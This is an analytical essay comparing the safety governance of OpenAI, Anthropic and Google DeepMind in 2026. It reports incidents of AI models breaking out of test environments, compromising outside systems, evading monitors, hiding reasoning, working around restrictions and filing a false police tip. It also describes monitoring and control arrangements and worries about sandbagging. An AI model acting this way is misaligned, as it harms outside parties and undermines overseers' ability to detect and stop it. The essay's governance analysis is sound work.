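The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators in May 2026, covers smaller disasters. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had left out of the second Preparedness Framework, and loss of control over a model. A model that poses no "severe harm" under the older framework could therefore still need a written justification under the newer one.

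Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless it adds enough protection. It must also record why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date. The limit depends on someone's judgement of what is acceptable, and OpenAI refers back to Appendix B for details of deployment decisions. The person who wants to release the model may therefore also be the one who decides that the risk is low enough.

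The rules for changing the document involve more people. The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five named officers may propose changes:

- the head of Safety Systems
- the head of Preparedness
- the chief information security officer
- the chief compliance officer
- the general counsel

OpenAI has announced no successor to Dylan Scandinaro as head of Preparedness, so one of these posts may be empty.

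The legal department runs the process, determines which updates the framework needs, and helps set the terms of a review that the company must complete at least once a year. This is a sensible job for lawyers when a document is meant to show compliance with several laws. They are less well placed to notice that a biology test has become too easy, so they depend on the technical staff who may propose changes. For changes to the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and Leadership decides.

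OpenAI must give the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland any material changes "for oversight", and publish the changes with reasons within 30 days. The framework does not require either body's consent. OpenAI Ireland is the legal provider of OpenAI's most advanced models in the EU and is responsible for following the European code. OpenAI does not specify whether the Irish board could keep a model off the European market after the chief executive had approved it.

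### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and the company was running them with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. The incident happened during testing, which a company does well before anyone decides on a release.

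OpenAI made a series of decisions over the following months about what to stop and what to restart. Several concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Right after the incident | Stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let work resume case by case |
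| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, and paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter controls |
| By 18 August | Had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release; still held back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
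| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |

The Critical designation was OpenAI's first. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

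In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new requirements and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself). OpenAI wrote the requirements when it already had the model and decided for itself that they were good enough, which weakens the argument that they were the missing standard and that OpenAI therefore followed its rule. On 18 August it still described the revision of the framework as future work, and it released Astra 16 days later.

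OpenAI did publish some of the evidence behind the release. *Path to Astra* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. When tested with requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for Sol. These are OpenAI's own tests, and a model that behaves well in a simulation may not do so elsewhere, but the improvement is large.

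OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, the kind of narrower release that the Safety Advisory Group can recommend. The company acknowledged that the restriction would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI published four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, but it did not mention the group's recommendation or name the person who made the final decision in any of them. It explained why "we" thought the model safe enough, but not whether the advisers and the chief executive agreed. An outsider would need to know that to judge how much influence the advisers have.

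### The 30-minute rule

Under Appendix B's fast track for urgent risks, the Safety Advisory Group handles a report quickly and its chair arranges an immediate response with Leadership. This may still be too slow if a model is breaking into another computer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a faster procedure for work already under way.

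As the model runs, automated monitors inspect its internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough monitors, which examine its actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

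Staff might be paged at night because a model in training seems to have reached a server outside its test environment. If a researcher thinks the server belongs to OpenAI but can't prove it, the teams should stop the run under the rule. This applies even if the researcher is probably right and the company loses a night's work on thousands of processors. During an alarm, staff who want to continue have to show that nothing is wrong, whereas before a release the advisers have to persuade Leadership that the model is too dangerous.

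This is the clearest power to stop work that OpenAI has publicly given to people below the top executives, but it is narrow. The teams may pause an activity, which could be a single test, and the rule gives them no say over whether the company later releases the model. OpenAI did not explain who prevails if the teams disagree, or who may order a restart.

The rule is useful only where monitors are running. OpenAI previously concentrated monitoring on its staff's use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use with tools.

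OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The percentage is of that compute, not of OpenAI's total. Unlike the 20% once promised to the Superalignment team, the amount grows with the activity being monitored. As long as the requirement holds, a manager can't avoid using the extra compute by running the models unmonitored.

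Monitors can also miss things, and the 30 minutes only start when an alarm goes off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. The evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring over the summer and reported in October that it had gaps.

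### A second pause and the rules of November

About three weeks after the large run resumed, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. This second pause counts both for and against the arrangements made in August, because the stricter isolation had failed to contain a model, but the company noticed and was willing to stop its most valuable work again.

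During that pause, OpenAI proposed that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. This would be modelled on the safety case used in aviation and nuclear power, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. Someone who wants to continue a run would have to explain why it is safe in advance, rather than in response to an alarm.

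By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before each move to wider use. Appendix B already covered systems meant for employees alone, but only if they substantially extended what agents could do. The new reviews matter because a model can do harm long before launch. For Astra, OpenAI had already introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model has to pass before staff may use it. How strict such a test is in practice depends on who can grant an exception. Unless OpenAI has changed Appendix B, Leadership still makes the final decision on a deployment.

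OpenAI now runs frontier training without an internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the new rules, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. People can also order a stop, which ends the model's output on a research job within 35 seconds. They probably do this through Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists under 9 November as a way "to track and stop AI workloads". With a central halt, staff no longer have to find out who is running a job and on which machines before they can end it, but they still need the authority to order a stop and the confidence to use it.

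OpenAI also began to let outsiders examine some of this. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to work on site assessing the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of results. Such assessors can find faults that OpenAI's own staff have missed or grown used to. They are closer to Calder's auditors than to its risk officer, because they assess the arrangements while the company still makes the decisions.

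### Staff who object

An employee who thinks a release violates the Preparedness Framework can report it under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. The company promises to track and investigate such reports and correct any problems it finds. Employees may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive details. Without that summary, someone who knows only their own part of the testing could hardly tell whether management ignored the group's advice. An employee's report can also trigger the separate safety incident procedure in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, under which staff judge how serious the event is and alert the relevant teams.

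In all these cases the company investigates itself. Neither framework identifies who handles a complaint about the chief executive's decision, or gives the person complaining a way to take it directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

Employees who go outside the company can lose their jobs. In early October 2026, Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the accusation does not establish what the researchers shared or why. Any defence would depend on facts missing from the accusation, such as whether the material concerned a danger to the public and whether the researchers had first tried internal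 channels.

A company has good reasons to punish some leaks. Details of how its monitors work, for instance, would help anyone trying to get a model past them. But dismissals like these can also discourage colleagues from taking a well-founded warning to outsiders, and the public can't easily tell such a warning from a harmful leak while the information remains secret. The embedded assessments may give employees a safer way to speak, since the protocols include discussions with them. OpenAI announced the assessments about six weeks after news of the dismissals, though there is no evidence that the dismissals prompted them.

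## Anthropic: a named officer, a board and a trust

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence about a model's risks is good enough and what the company may do next. The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's frontier safety framework. A board of directors and an independent trust sit above them, but usually receive the decision after the two have made it.

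Anthropic's framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival or to the stability of the world order. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its web page about the policy.

Who makes the decisions matters more now that the policy contains fewer fixed limits. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic withdrew that general promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay its work in some situations, for example when it has an exceptionally capable model and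 clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, its leaders weigh the risks against the benefits and publish their reasons.

### The officer's six duties

Anthropic lists six duties for the officer and leaves room for others:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the risk assessments
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
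- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches
- making judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies

Unlike Calder's risk officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations, this officer has the power of approval. A model appears to need the agreement of both the officer and the chief executive, so either can stop it. But Anthropic does not specify what happens if they disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. If the chief executive could replace the officer at will, the officer's veto would be much weaker than the list suggests.

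Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. He held the office in December 2025, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing rules. The current policy does not name the officer, so Kaplan may have handed over since.

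In the three lines model, a chief science officer belongs at the top of the first line. Anthropic gave that executive the second line's job as well, whereas the European code would separate the two roles. Anthropic's arrangement has advantages, since a chief science officer understands how the company trains its models and a co-founder is harder to push aside than a hired risk manager. But Kaplan was partly responsible for the research and had reason to want it to succeed, while also having to judge its risks.

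### From draft to decision

The Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, is the main document that the officer and the chief executive approve. It covers all publicly deployed models, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. For each threat, Anthropic describes what the models can do, what protections it has and how much risk remains. It must also explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk.

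Internal experts carry out the assessments and draft a report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to review it as well. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the officer, who make the "ultimate determination" on the assessment and any plans that depend on it. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust.

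Sending directors the criticism as well as the finished report is a useful precaution, because the report alone would not show them what the experts had argued about. At least 200 employees also receive the full text. Until July, Anthropic had promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some material was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

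Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misaligned models in high-stakes settings on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also includes Claude's review of this assessment. Claude may well find errors in the argument, but its approval is poor evidence of its own safety, because a misaligned model would also have a reason to approve.

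Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for every release, and the officer can approve a much stronger model without waiting for the next report. If Anthropic releases that model to the public, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks. If only employees use it, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must then assess whether the decision to let staff use the model still seems reasonable. The trust gets regular briefings in the meantime, including on training and test results, but employees may have been using the model for months before the trust reads the full assessment.

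### When the board and the trust must agree

The main exception concerns "marginal risk", the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers are already causing. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, Anthropic might accept that a model would help a small group make a biological weapon and that this danger is serious, but argue that releasing it would change little because two competitors already sell equally capable models with weaker filters.

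It is sensible to require extra approval when the comparison with competitors plays a "major role" in the decision, because any developer in a race that wants to release a model can use its competitors as a convenient justification. OpenAI allows its leadership to relax safeguards in a similar situation without the board's consent. Anthropic's requirement is weak, however, because the chief executive and the officer can avoid the extra approval by treating the comparison as a minor consideration, and Anthropic does not specify who checks their judgement.

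Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must arrange it. The trust must also approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive a nearly complete text and may publish their criticism, apart from confidential information.

| Matter | Who decides | Board | Trust |
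|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and officer | Informed afterwards | Informed afterwards |
| Risk Report relying heavily on marginal risk | Chief executive and officer, then board and trust | Must approve | Must approve |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Consulted | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and officer | Must approve | Consulted |

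The last row weakens the second, because the board could vote to abolish the trust's right of approval after only consulting the trust. The trust's real protection is therefore its power to choose directors.

Unless the trust requests one, Anthropic must get a full outside review only if the public version of the report leaves out information that matters for judging the risk and the report covers a "highly capable" model. A highly capable model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is met if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation plausibly accounts for much of the acceleration.

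On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this judgement on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. If so, Anthropic may have reached the threshold as a company without yet having a model whose Risk Report requires an outside review.

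Anthropic has also let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents this as a voluntary first step towards industry-wide rules. They can see more than someone reading a report, but Anthropic could end the arrangement because it is voluntary.

About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could confirm that the board received a Risk Report on time, but has no mandate to decide whether the report's conclusion was right. The shortfalls that Anthropic (2026) records from the policy's first year show why this limit matters. One set of tests was three days late. In other tests, staff had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several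 answers. A procedural reviewer could spot the late tests more easily, but the missing techniques could have led the company to underestimate what its model could do, a risk Anthropic judged to be low.

### Reporting a breach

If an evaluator thinks a Risk Report understates how much a model could help with a dangerous virus, they can report this as a possible breach of the policy, anonymously if necessary. The available recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct any breach it finds and keep a record. The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, including unfounded ones, and Anthropic must promptly tell it about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

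If the evaluator goes to the officer, the investigator will be someone who approved the report, oversaw the resources for the tests behind it and decides what the policy requires. The second recipient solves only part of this problem, because an executive outside the officer's reporting line can still work for the chief executive, who approved the same report.

Anthropic also requires complaints about the officer's own conduct to go to at least one member of the board, but that member need not be independent of management. Both Dario Amodei and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, are directors, and AIWI found in 2025 that complaints about the officer went to the president. Anthropic could have kept that arrangement and still met the rule. The safeguard would be stronger if such complaints had to go to a director chosen by the trust, or to the trust itself. However, neither of OpenAI's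 frameworks gives employees this direct route to the board.

Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation if they report breaches, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 it published a revision that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Protection from retaliation is important because most people complain internally first. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had done so, as had 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. These figures show that people who report internally can still face retaliation. They don't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than going outside, because the 95% figure partly reflects how many people report internally first.

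### How much power the trust has

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, to keep the company to its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. They also receive advance notice of certain major board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

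In October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, lists the members as Neil Buddy Shah, a global health expert who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose their own successors.

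Anthropic went public on 19 November. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when safety and profit conflict. Ordinary investors mostly cannot, because the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

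The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders can fill the other three. The trust has less control over one of its four seats. If it appoints someone to that seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the decision to a vote of the employees. In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders could therefore each count on three directors, and the employees might choose the seventh.

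Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support the second criticism. A former central banker can recognise when managers are hiding bad news, but may not notice that the managers have chosen a virology test that is too easy.

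Other critics focus on secrecy and day-to-day control. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders don't know how the shareholders might dissolve it. Before the company went public, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, so the trust's directors made up only half of the board, and Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties.

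The argument for the trust is that it still has considerable powers. It can replace three directors without anyone's consent, and employees vote on the fourth only if the committee objects. The employees might well support the trust, since Amodei writes that many of them joined because of the company's responsible practices, though those who own shares would lose money if a long delay hurt the business. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque but says it can stop company decisions. The trust can do so directly when a Risk Report relies on marginal risk. The trustees can also get outside expertise by ordering an external review whenever they doubt what the managers tell them.

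OpenAI's 2023 boardroom dispute suggests why Anthropic gave its employees a vote. A staff revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back four days after his dismissal. A legal right to remove an executive is of little use if the staff will leave too. Anthropic has made its employees' influence official and limited it to one seat, but if the trust replaced directors to stop a popular launch, it could still face a similar revolt.

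### The teams that do the work

Anthropic has published much more about its safety teams' work than about who manages them. Jan Leike joined in May 2024 to lead alignment research, soon after leaving OpenAI's Superalignment team. TechCrunch reported then that he would report to Kaplan. While Kaplan held both posts, he therefore oversaw at least part of the alignment work as well as the research it was meant to make safe, and he also approved the risk assessments.

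The interpretability team studies what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. The team changed its priorities in December 2026. Jack Lindsey explained the background in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, a model trained to admit mistakes in conversation might still hide them when it works alone on a long programming task. If training often fails in this way, a good score on tests that resemble the training is weak evidence for a Risk Report. A method that could detect inside the model whether the training had generalised would be valuable to whoever has to approve the report.

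The Safeguards Team enforces Anthropic's rules for users. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. This figure indicates the scale of the work, but not how many dangerous users the team missed or how many harmless ones it banned.

Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes a group that tests the limits of what AI systems can do, especially in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. The group also develops defences and turns technical findings into evidence for governments and companies. This is a wider job than attacking a model's filters before a release. In 2025 Logan Graham led the team, which was part of the policy organisation under another co-founder, Jack Clark. It therefore had a separate reporting line from the alignment researchers, although both lines led to a co-founder.

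Anthropic's information security plans from October 2024 included requiring several people to authorise access to the model weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders. An Executive Risk Council, sponsored by senior management, was to oversee the security programmes.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company grades its own progress and may change the goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that could get past the filters on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. (A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find.) According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It used an automated system, which it compared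 with bounties run between April and September. A team can cite a dated goal when it asks for staff or computing power, even if missing the goal would carry no penalty.

### The false police tip

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect the incident and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

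Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other actions that Claude had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

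A two-month delay can come from slow detection or slow escalation. If nobody read the record of the tip until September, the monitoring failed, and the remedy is better automated searches of the records. If an engineer read it in July and nobody then told the police, the monitoring worked but the management failed, and the remedy is a rule about whom to tell and how soon. The published total does not show which problem was larger.

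The August Risk Report describes two kinds of protection that bear on such cases. Isolated test environments and other blocks are meant to prevent an action. Offline monitoring searches the records of what models have done, including during training and evaluations, but can only find a problem afterwards. OpenAI has a 30-minute target for alerts, while Anthropic aims for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them. The Philadelphia case shows that someone also has to read the results and act on them.

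The Responsible Scaling Policy probably did not help much here, because it concerns catastrophic risk. A false tip from one of Anthropic's smaller models would not by itself require the officer to make a decision or the company to notify the trust, and the policy sets no deadline for notifying outsiders affected by a model. But Anthropic would depend on some of the same monitoring to catch a far more dangerous action.

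Anthropic disclosed more serious incidents sooner. Between 30 July and 9 September, it reported four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. That judgement makes the incidents a matter for the alignment researchers as well as for the engineers who set up the tests.

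*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Amodei announced the pause in an essay, eleven days after the company went public. Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause even when none of its commitments requires it. The pause is a real commercial sacrifice, but it applies only to general release, and the summer's incidents happened during tests and internal use.

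## Google DeepMind: review councils inside a large company

Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models inside a company that already had large departments for security, law, and trust and safety. Google divides decisions about a model among several committees, and it has published more about the advisory committees than about the one that gives approval. According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), the approving body is Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. Google did not name the forum's chair or members in the report. The table shows the arrangement in early 2026.

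| Body | Leaders or members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not named | Approves the release of models |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Reviews research, projects and collaborations, and advises the teams behind them |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Analyses extreme risks from future AGI and recommends safety measures |
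| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks |

### What the councils can do

The Responsibility and Safety Council judges work against Google's AI Principles, the company's published commitments on how it develops AI. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page calls it a "longstanding internal review group" that advises research and product teams on their highest-impact work. In December 2025 Google DeepMind added that the council monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments. These descriptions give the council a role in reviewing and advising, but not the power to refuse a release.

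Google DeepMind's choice of leaders fits the European code better than Anthropic's arrangement does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was also its chief science officer, who has more at stake in a research result than a chief operating officer does. But Anthropic's officer approves decisions, while Ibrahim and King lead an advisory body.

Legg's council looks further ahead. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) explained in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* that it analyses the risks of AGI and works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates particular projects. The AGI Futures Council is the only one of the four on which Alphabet directors are known to sit. They hear about long-term dangers there, but the council also covers scientific projects and international standards, and Google doesn't describe directors using it to examine a model before launch. Anthropic's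 directors, by contrast, receive each Risk Report along with the internal criticism of it.

The technical staff work below these councils. In August 2024 Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan described the AGI Safety and Alignment team in a post on the Alignment Forum. Half of the team did alignment research, and the other half, Frontier Safety, worked on the company's frontier safety framework and tested models for dangerous capabilities. Legg was the team's executive sponsor. The team belonged to a wider AI safety and alignment organisation under Dragan, which also trained the then-current Gemini models to be safe.

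If that structure still holds, the people who measure dangerous capabilities and the people who train models for safety share a manager, as they have at OpenAI since July 2026. Legg both sponsored the research team and led the council that recommends safety measures. This arrangement gives the researchers a powerful ally, but it makes the council a less independent judge of whether their methods are good enough.

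### An unnamed "governance function"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published 17 April 2026) sets out what has to happen before a release. It is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no protective measures. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and the automation of AI research.

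Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. One concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level if it can discover enough about its surroundings and get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. For later versions, staff compare the new model with the last one they fully assessed. They repeat the assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier case that the risks were acceptable. This avoids a lot of testing when a company releases a model every few weeks, but it makes the comparison an important safety decision.

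The assessment relies on "early warning evaluations". Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level so that staff can tell when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If a model crosses the threshold, staff study it more closely and draw up a response plan. They build safeguards, attack them, and estimate the remaining risk. A model that has reached a critical level also needs a safety case.

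The evidence then goes to "the appropriate governance function", which must find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release. This is probably the Launch Review forum, since it approves model releases, but the framework does not connect the two. In the framework's three-sentence section on governance, Google calls its structure "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but no council, officer or board committee.

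The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the tracked levels but calls this section thin, and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. It adds that version 3.1 was the first to appear without a press release. Google DeepMind instead described the change in a passage added to its September 2025 post about version 3.0, which people who had already read it had little reason to revisit.

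If a competitor already sells a model that is equally good at helping with cyberattacks and has weaker filters, Google may also treat this as a reason to think its own release would add little risk. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on such an argument. Google requires no extra approval and lists the comparison as one of several factors, alongside the strength of its safeguards and the record of past misuse.

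For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google requires safeguards on a model's behaviour only when it releases the model outside the company. For misalignment and the automation of research, it also requires them for "high-risk" internal deployment. Neither requirement covers further development, although the security measures that protect the weights do. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, requires safeguards during development for a model at its Critical threshold.

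### Gemini 4 Argon

The developers of a Google model run development evaluations during training to see whether each version is improving. People outside the development team run assurance evaluations, which inform release decisions. Developers who know the questions on a safety test can unintentionally train the model towards them, so a separate group is more likely to get an accurate result.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, Fortune (2025) reported. Critics argued that Google had broken promises it made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. The tests may well have been sound, but people were already using the model before anyone outside the company could examine the results. Google later published a short overview, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a detailed technical report only after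 the 2.5 series became generally available.

Google published more, and sooner, for Gemini 4 Argon, its most advanced public model. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The next day, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the first users were a small group of trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the same date for Argon's card, and a much longer safety report came out that month.

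The framework allows Google to skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the remaining risk. A programme like Fairwind might qualify because it is small and Google vets the users. The case is less clear because access without guardrails removes one of the protections that would normally keep the risk low.

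Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the three kinds of misuse in the framework, with independent external testing for each. In the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google also considers whether the model could tell it was being tested, or did badly on purpose. This matters to anyone approving a release, because a model that hides its abilities could score below every threshold.

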